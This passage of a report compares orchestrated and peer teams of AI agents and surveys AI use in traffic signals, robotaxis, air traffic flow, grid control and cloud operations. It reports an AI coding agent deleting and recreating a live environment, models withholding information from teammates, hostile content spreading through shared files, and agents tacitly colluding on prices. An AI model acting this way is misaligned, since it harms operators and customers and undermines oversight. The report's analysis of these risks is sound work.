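The figures are estimates of how much extra work failed coordination caused, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio between a team and a single agent at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing the average failure rates gives 1.18 (0.630/0.534) for independent agents and 1.01 for a team with an orchestrator.

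The amplification factor also did little to explain which teams succeeded. Its effect was not significant once the researchers controlled for other measures, such as the number of turns (p = 0.658). They found that amplification hurt more on tasks where a single agent was already good (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correcting for testing 19 effects. They also used a single value of the factor for each layout, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between layouts.

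Their count of error types is better evidence that checking helps. The rate of contradictions was 12.3 to 18.7 percent for single agents, 11.5 percent with peers and 9.1 percent with an orchestrator. Agents also forgot earlier information less often in both kinds of team, and least often with an orchestrator. Misunderstandings between agents appeared in 1.8 percent of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2 percent with peers and 12.4 percent in teams that combined the two.

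### What a checker is worth

Suppose a task has four parts, each done by a different agent, and each agent gets its part wrong 10 percent of the time. If one wrong part spoils the result, the team succeeds 0.9⁴ = 66 percent of the time and fails 34 percent. A single agent that did all four parts with the same error rate would fail just as often, so dividing the work does not cause these errors.

Now add a checker that catches three errors in four. With $n$ parts, an error rate of $p$ and a share $c$ of errors caught, the chance of failure is

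$$P = 1 - \big[1 - p\,(1-c)\big]^n$$

With checking, each part stays wrong 2.5 percent of the time, and the team fails 9.6 percent of the time instead of 34 percent. Either an orchestrator or a peer can do the checking.

An orchestrator also makes mistakes. If it divides the task wrongly 5 percent of the time and nobody notices, the chance of failure rises from 9.6 to 14 percent.

The formula assumes that the checker is as likely to catch one error as another. Suppose instead that the checker would have made half of the workers' mistakes itself and so misses all of those. It then catches only 37.5 percent of errors, and the team fails 23 percent of the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves limits on error for designs in which a second agent must approve an action, and the proof allows for this kind of overlap in the agents' mistakes.

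### Models that make the same mistake

Models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested many models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the models had the right answer.

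Better models do not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree on wrong answers more often when both are accurate, when they come from the same developer, or when they share a base design. An orchestrator that checks workers running on its own model is therefore likely to miss many of their mistakes. The two British flight-plan computers had the same weakness because both ran the same program.

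The pattern also appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters have errors of the same typical size and a correlation of $r$, averaging their forecasts leaves a share $(1+2r)/3$ of a single forecaster's squared error. That share would be 33 percent for independent forecasters, 47 percent for people with a correlation of 0.2, and 85 percent for the three models.

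*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study of 67 models, shows that correlation between pairs of models does not fully describe the problem. If a team must choose one of its members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every member gets wrong, and teams with the same correlations can have different values of $\beta$.

In this invented example, models X, Y and Z answer four equal-sized groups of questions. The table lists which models are wrong in each group.

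| Questions | Wrong in team 1 | Wrong in team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | None | X, Y and Z |
| Group B | X and Y | X |
| Group C | X and Z | Y |
| Group D | Y and Z | Z |

In both teams, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them. Independent errors would overlap by the same amount, so the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. But team 1 always has a member with the right answer, while all the members of team 2 are wrong together on a quarter of the questions.

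But the team also has to pick out the right answer when one of its models has it. If the wrong models agree with each other, a majority vote in team 1 is right only on group A, or 25 percent of the questions. In team 2 it is right on 75 percent, which is the most that team can reach. The models that took the Colombian law test were like team 1: at least one nearly always had the right answer, but voting often failed to pick it. A checker helps find the right answer only if it can test answers against something outside the models, such as the text of a law or the result of running a program.

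### A faulty member

Experiments with deliberate faults appear to disagree about which layout is more robust. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a study in which researchers inserted mistakes into some agents' answers to imitate clumsy or malicious agents. A hierarchical team lost 5.5 percent of its performance, while teams with two other structures lost 10.5 and 23.7 percent. When the researchers let agents challenge one another's answers and added an inspector to review them, the teams recovered from up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

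In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the messages between agents rather than the agents' answers. They delayed, dropped, shortened or corrupted messages in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for teams in a chain and 3.2 percent for hierarchical teams.

Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came when faults hit the messages that pass evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the final decision. If such a message got lost, a flat team could still get the evidence by another route, but the chain and the hierarchy could not. When faults hit earlier messages, such as requests for work, the layouts differed by less than one percentage point.

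The studies are compatible, because a hierarchy can have a good checker and still depend on a single path to it. A team could keep the checker and avoid that dependence if workers also saved their evidence where the orchestrator could find it again. Zhou and colleagues tested similar protections and found that they worked only when the fault left at least one path intact.

About a fifth of these failures gave no immediate sign. That share rose to 76 percent when part of a message was missing, because the rest still read like a normal message. Ohio's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when their screens looked normal because the alarms had stopped. Changing to a better model fixed only 0.2 to 4.5 percent of the failed runs, while changing to a flat layout fixed 19 to 27 percent.

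The effect of an error depends on where it occurs as well as on the layout. In a chain of three agents, the other two can still correct an error by the first, but an error by the last goes straight into the answer. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each agent reacts to wrong information, and combined these measurements to predict how much an error would change the final answer in six layouts. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual effects, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. Using the method to find the weakest agent and giving that agent relevant documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 percent more tokens.

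### A weak or mistaken leader

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an orchestrator's failure affects more of the work than a worker's, because the orchestrator plans the work and combines the results. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) traced failed runs to the agent responsible and found that orchestrators and planners caused 18 to 29 percent of failures, while agents that browsed websites or edited files caused about half. The orchestrator's share is considerable for a single agent in a team of several. If it divides a task badly, the mistake may also go unnoticed until much later, when the parts don't fit together. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) calls the orchestrator the bottleneck, because it tends to lose its overview during long tasks.

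Kim and colleagues tested what happens when the leader is less capable than its workers. They paired a strong and a weak model from the same company, tried each as leader, and counted the web-browsing tasks each team solved.

| Company | Strong leader, weak workers | Weak leader, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% |
| Google | 18% | 23% |

Strong workers mattered more than a strong leader in all three pairs, but only by 2 to 5 tasks in a hundred. A weak leader is also a milder problem than one that confidently gives wrong orders. Workers that see only their own part of a task are unlikely to notice that the plan is wrong.

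### Peers that do not share

Peers don't depend on one leader, but they have to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, researchers told agents to maximize the group's revenue in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

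In traffic, a loss can come from conflicting interests or from missing information, and the same distinction is useful for teams of AI agents. An explicit protocol roughly doubled the results of models that cooperated but weren't competent enough at the task. Models that withheld information improved when the researchers gave them small rewards for sharing it. Routers within one company's network don't withhold information, because the routing protocol makes each one report the state of its links.

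Coding agents have trouble working together too. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) found that two models together did worse than one alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse in a team, and that letting the stronger agent start helps. This gives the pair a little leadership without an orchestrator.

Peers can also spread harmful content. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which hostile material in shared work files reached 60 to 80 percent of the agents over up to eight handoffs.

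### Mixing the two

Leaders and peers have different weaknesses, so a design in between might do better than either. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, using the same five agents and one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, in every design. At one extreme, a central agent received the whole question, chose workers and reviewed their results. At the other, the question went to the peers, and each could answer it, split it or pass it on.

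Between the two extremes, a coordinator divided the question into parts and sent each part at random to either the central agent or the peers. The researchers varied the size of the parts and the share that went to the peers, which gave 13 settings. They ran these settings on five collections of reasoning questions. They tested one collection, MMLU-Pro, twice to see whether the kind of experience the agents carried over from earlier questions mattered.

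An in-between setting had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases.

| Questions | All central | All peers | Best | Setting with the best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 21.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% | All peers, question undivided |
| AIME | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | Larger parts, 20% to peers |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | Small parts, all to peers |
| MMLU-Pro, experience from MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | Small parts, 50% to peers (tied with larger parts, almost none to peers) |
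| R-Bench-T | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | Larger parts, almost none to peers |
| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | Small parts, almost none to peers |

The last column shows that mixing was probably not the main cause of the gains. AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the only case where a real mixture of central and peer work was the sole winner, and sending almost nothing to the peers did nearly as well there, at 65.9 percent. In three other cases, nearly every part went to the same side. Peng and colleagues warn that the results do not show that mixing causes the gains, and suggest that dividing the question contributed.

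The BBH results support that explanation. Dividing the questions while leaving almost everything with the central agent raised its accuracy from 21.7 to 75.0 percent, so this central agent handled undivided questions badly. A better one would have been harder to beat. The comparison also favors settings between the two extremes, because the best of 13 settings, each run only two or three times, will often beat the extremes partly by luck. Some gains, such as the 17 points on R-Bench-T, are too large to be luck alone. But the study is better evidence for dividing up reasoning questions than for any specific balance between a leader and peers.

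### Tasks that cannot wait

In all of these tests, agents had time to think, and failing a task only lowered their score. Controlling traffic signals, generators and aircraft requires decisions by a deadline, and many of the actions cannot be undone.

Extra turns matter more when time is short. If each turn takes two seconds, a single agent with 7.2 turns would need about 14 seconds. A team with an orchestrator takes 27.7 turns and would need about 18 seconds, even if its three workers were always busy at the same time. In NERC's example from the western American grid, frequency reached its lowest point after about ten seconds, so neither arrangement could replace a governor. Both would be fast enough for planning a ground delay program or for a calculation that repeats every five minutes, such as economic dispatch.

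A simulation of decisions for a Mars rover supports the same conclusion. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compared one model that received all the information with a team of separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The team was much slower, and its decisions scored slightly lower, though the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

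Peers can also struggle to agree by a deadline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a classic result in computer science that if messages can take any length of time and one participant may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will agree. They can't tell a crashed peer from a slow one, so they may wait forever. Practical protocols assume that messages usually arrive within some time limit. Peers controlling equipment would therefore need a deadline and a safe default action in case they haven't agreed by then. The collision-avoidance devices on two airliners can coordinate in seconds because they exchange short, fixed messages and choose from only a few instructions.

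Average scores are also the wrong measure for such systems. A team that answers 63 percent of financial questions correctly does much better than one agent that answers 35 percent, but an operator would first want to know what happens in the other 37 percent, how many customers or flights a wrong decision would affect, and whether anyone would notice in time. Of the studies here, the fault experiments come closest to covering this, but their results are mostly counts of failed tasks that don't reflect how bad each failure was.

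The tests may make teams look worse than they would be in practice, because in the planning tasks a single agent could see everything and a second agent had nothing to add. In contrast, operators in any one control room could not see the whole of the failing grid in Ohio, and staff at any one airport did not know where all the crews were after Southwest's mass cancellations. When the information starts out in different places, agents have to send messages with or without a leader. The useful comparison is then between sending all the messages to an orchestrator and exchanging them among peers, and benchmarks that give every agent all the information do not test this.

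## What have operators handed to AI so far, and with what limits?

Operators of traffic signals, power grids and airspace have so far used AI mostly to forecast and advise, while people and older programs still make the changes. AI has more freedom to act in robotaxis and in the computer systems of some technology companies. In several recent failures there, the person who was supposed to check the AI's work had too little time or information to do it well.

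### Signal timing

Google's Green Light program advises about 20 cities. It models traffic from Google Maps data and suggests changes to a city's existing signal timing plans, including offsets that create green waves. City engineers choose which suggestions to adopt and can install one in as little as five minutes on existing equipment, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Boston has used the advice to retime or coordinate more than 100 intersections (City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*). Vancouver joined in 2026 and can leave with 60 days' notice (Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026)).

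If a suggestion is bad, drivers wait longer until an engineer restores the old plan. Crossing streets still cannot get a green light at the same time, because the conflict monitor in each cabinet works as before.

Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* reports up to 30 percent fewer stops, based on the company's own before-and-after comparisons in 2022 and 2023. That figure is the best result, not the usual one, and some of the gain probably comes from replacing an old signal plan, as it did in Birmingham, Michigan. Learned controllers that switch the traffic lights themselves are still mostly in simulation.

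### Robotaxis at dark signals

Waymo's driverless taxis act by themselves. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025)), and many traffic signals went dark. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the company's cars handled a power outage. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion, though Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage. The company paused its service, told the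 cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves.

A small staff can normally answer every car's requests because cars meet odd situations at different times, but a blackout puts the whole fleet in the same odd situation at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 120 requests an hour and the cars normally send 60. If a blackout raises requests to 200 an hour, the backlog grows by 80 an hour. After an hour and a half, 120 cars are waiting and the next one to ask will wait an hour.

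Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving the cars information about regional power failures so they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checking. Waymo does not report how often a confirmation kept a car from making a mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much the change reduces safety.

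### Flow management and air traffic control

In June 2026 the FAA hired a startup, Air Space Intelligence, to supply two linked programs described in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026). One, FMDS, will replace the decades-old system that the Command Center uses to balance flights against capacity. The other, SMART, uses AI to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times before aircraft take off.

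Specialists at one site near Washington study SMART's recommendations and send them to the Command Center, which relays them to controllers around the country for consideration (ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026)). The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* fact sheet describes a planning layer, with controllers still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The first deployment covered only airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying. A bad recommendation that nobody caught could therefore lengthen a flight's route or crowd a sector, but controllers and TCAS would still be in place to prevent a collision.

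The FAA says that in an early test around Washington, SMART helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes and 80 gallons of fuel. The time saved totals 30 hours, which is small in a country with tens of thousands of flights a day. These savings, like the western power market's, depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office in October to audit the software. They wrote that front-line staff had little say in its design and limited training, and worried that it could interfere with controllers' judgment or invent safety-critical information. Alaska Airlines dispatchers have used a tool from the same company. They doubted it at first but came to accept it as a decision aid. Skeptics question whether a tool for one airline's dispatchers can scale to all of American airspace (OPB's *The FAA wants to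 reboot the nation's airspace* (2026)).

On November 13, 2026, three days after SMART went into use nationwide, the FAA stopped all departures in the country for almost five hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the agency's telecommunications network and disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of its 22 en route centers. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, and the network settled when its contractor, L3Harris, blocked both. SMART does not feed data to the air traffic control system, and the evidence suggests it did not cause the stoppage. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

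The FAA blamed its old network, not its modernization program. Two weeks later, L3Harris traced the flood to two types of router that could not work together, and said that switching a circuit from copper to fiber had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). L3Harris had also been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The old equipment was fragile, but replacing it seems to have contributed to the flood.

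Researchers in Britain are studying whether AI could do an air traffic controller's job. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, trains AI agents on a digital copy of real airspace and assesses them with a framework based on the course for trainee controllers. The partners planned an experiment for 2026 in which an agent would receive live data about aircraft (Aerospace America). In such a shadow trial, researchers compare the agent's choices with those of the controllers, who remain in command, so the agent's mistakes don't affect flights. The project's first live use came in autumn 2025, when NATS used the digital copy to assess job applicants (NATS (2026)).

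A trial over the North Atlantic goes a step further by using AI advice to change real flights. Models will pick small altitude changes that avoid forming long-lasting, warming contrails, and crews will make them through the usual air traffic control channels (Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off*). Test days will run over two winters, starting in 2026–27.

### Grid control rooms

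The AI uses that American grid operators have announced are mostly in planning and paperwork. In 2025, PJM said it would work with Google on AI tools to speed up its review of power plants that want to connect. The California ISO announced a pilot that uses a language model to read outage reports for its engineers. Neither tool operates equipment, but a missed report could still do harm, since engineers might make plans that rely on a line that is out of service.

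AI closer to the equipment is usually a small predictive model, not a language model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, describes typical uses at each level of an industrial system. Some modern controllers run small trained models that detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Vendors have also begun to build in models that predict grid frequency. An operator may therefore acquire AI without deciding to, just by buying new devices. CISA advises buyers to demand details of any AI inside and the ability to turn it off.

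Grid operators already let automatic generation control change setpoints without approving each change. Engineers accept this because they can work out in advance what the program will do for any area control error. That is harder with a trained model, which may also become less accurate when conditions drift from its training data.

### Agents that change live systems

Technology companies have let AI agents write code, investigate faults and sometimes repair running systems. Amazon's experience is the best documented, though the company and the press disagree about it.

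In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud lost Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let an AI coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem by itself, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage (The Decoder). Amazon blames a misconfigured role, the set of permissions that controls what a person or program may change, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. It says the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions.

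Amazon's account and the newspaper's conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon's statement does not deny that the agent deleted the environment. Correctly set permissions limit the damage from an agent's bad choice, whatever the reason for it. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, which treats the agent much like a new employee. Amazon calls the newspaper's claim of a second such event in its cloud business entirely false.

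Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026 (Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Press reports of an internal briefing linked a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" partly to changes made with AI's help (Fortune (2026)). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so having a person make the decision did not prevent the outage. Amazon also conceded that its systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

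The same weakness appeared on a larger scale that November, when outages hit several large American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed security patches. AI now finds software flaws much faster than staff can test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to install such patches alongside 3,000 of its own staff. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance defended installing patches quickly, because attackers can exploit a known flaw while engineers are still testing the fix.

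When a reviewer is overloaded, the number of bad patches approved grows faster than the workload. Suppose one patch in a hundred would break something, and a reviewer with 16 patches a day spends half an hour on each and catches 90 percent of the bad ones. One bad patch gets through about every two months. With 160 patches a day, the reviewer has three minutes for each and might catch only 20 percent of the bad ones. More than one would then get through every day, 80 times as many as before, from ten times the workload.

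### The rules

In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They also recommend automatic thresholds for returning to conventional control when the AI performs poorly, a manual or non-AI fallback for every process that uses AI, and logs that record the AI's actions under its own identity. Where possible, they advise sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection back in.

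The agencies warn that human oversight has limits, because problems can escalate before operators notice, false alarms wear operators down, and staff who rely on AI lose the skill of running equipment by hand. They also doubt that AI can always meet the timing that industrial control demands. A process too fast for AI is also too fast for a person to approve, so conventional devices such as governors and relays still have to control it.

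The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. Providers of such systems must manage their risks, keep logs and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A program that suggests longer green lights probably falls outside the high-risk category, while a learned replacement for a traffic signal's conflict monitor would fall inside it. Aircraft and air traffic equipment come mainly under the EU's separate aviation law.

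In the United States, NERC enforces mandatory standards on the companies that run the grid, whatever software they use. A utility that followed bad AI advice would still be accountable for the result. The FAA similarly leaves the job of keeping aircraft a safe distance apart to its controllers.

### Who should have the authority?

In the deployments above, AI usually advises and people decide. There is a good case for this, because bad advice has no effect until someone accepts it, responsibility is clear, and staff stay practiced in case the AI fails. But the case depends on people having enough time and information to disagree. Flow managers planning hours ahead often have both, while the Waymo staff and the people approving patches had too many decisions arriving at once.

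Boris Tane, a software engineer who has founded a company on the idea, wants to reverse the order. Agents would respond first to every outage, repair what they could, and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Lorin Hochstein compares such agents to the automation in control systems, regards them as the most complex software people have built, and expects strange failures (Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*). Tane's plan also has a weakness that Waymo found in its own. A large failure can present every agent with something new at once, and they would all call for help at the same time.

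Others want one accountable orchestrator above the agents. It could detect conflicts between them, and operators would have one log to read and one program to stop. San Francisco's gridlock supports this view. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the company treats each car as independent. But an orchestrator with authority over every agent also needs permission to do everything they can do, so a mistake like Amazon's misconfigured role would expose the whole system.

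The alternative is to give many agents narrow permissions and have them coordinate through a protocol. Each agent can damage only the systems it has permission to change, and companies that would never accept a common controller can still take part, as internet providers do with BGP. This matters for robotaxis too, since Waymo cannot direct a competitor's cars.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns about this design, arguing that agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together. This can happen when agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, when agents with different goals fight, or when agents cooperate but shouldn't. In one example of failed coordination, driving agents trained on different countries' road customs got in each other's way when an emergency vehicle approached.

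Supporters of protocols can answer that a shared convention would have prevented that failure, and that an orchestrator would not remove the problem as long as different companies own the agents. This answer works less well for unwanted cooperation, because a protocol gives agents a channel for it. Suppose the owners of rival power plants hand their bidding to AI agents. Even without exchanging messages, each agent could learn that prices stay high when all of them hold back some output. A market monitor could still catch them by comparing bids with costs, which does not require proof that the agents agreed to anything.
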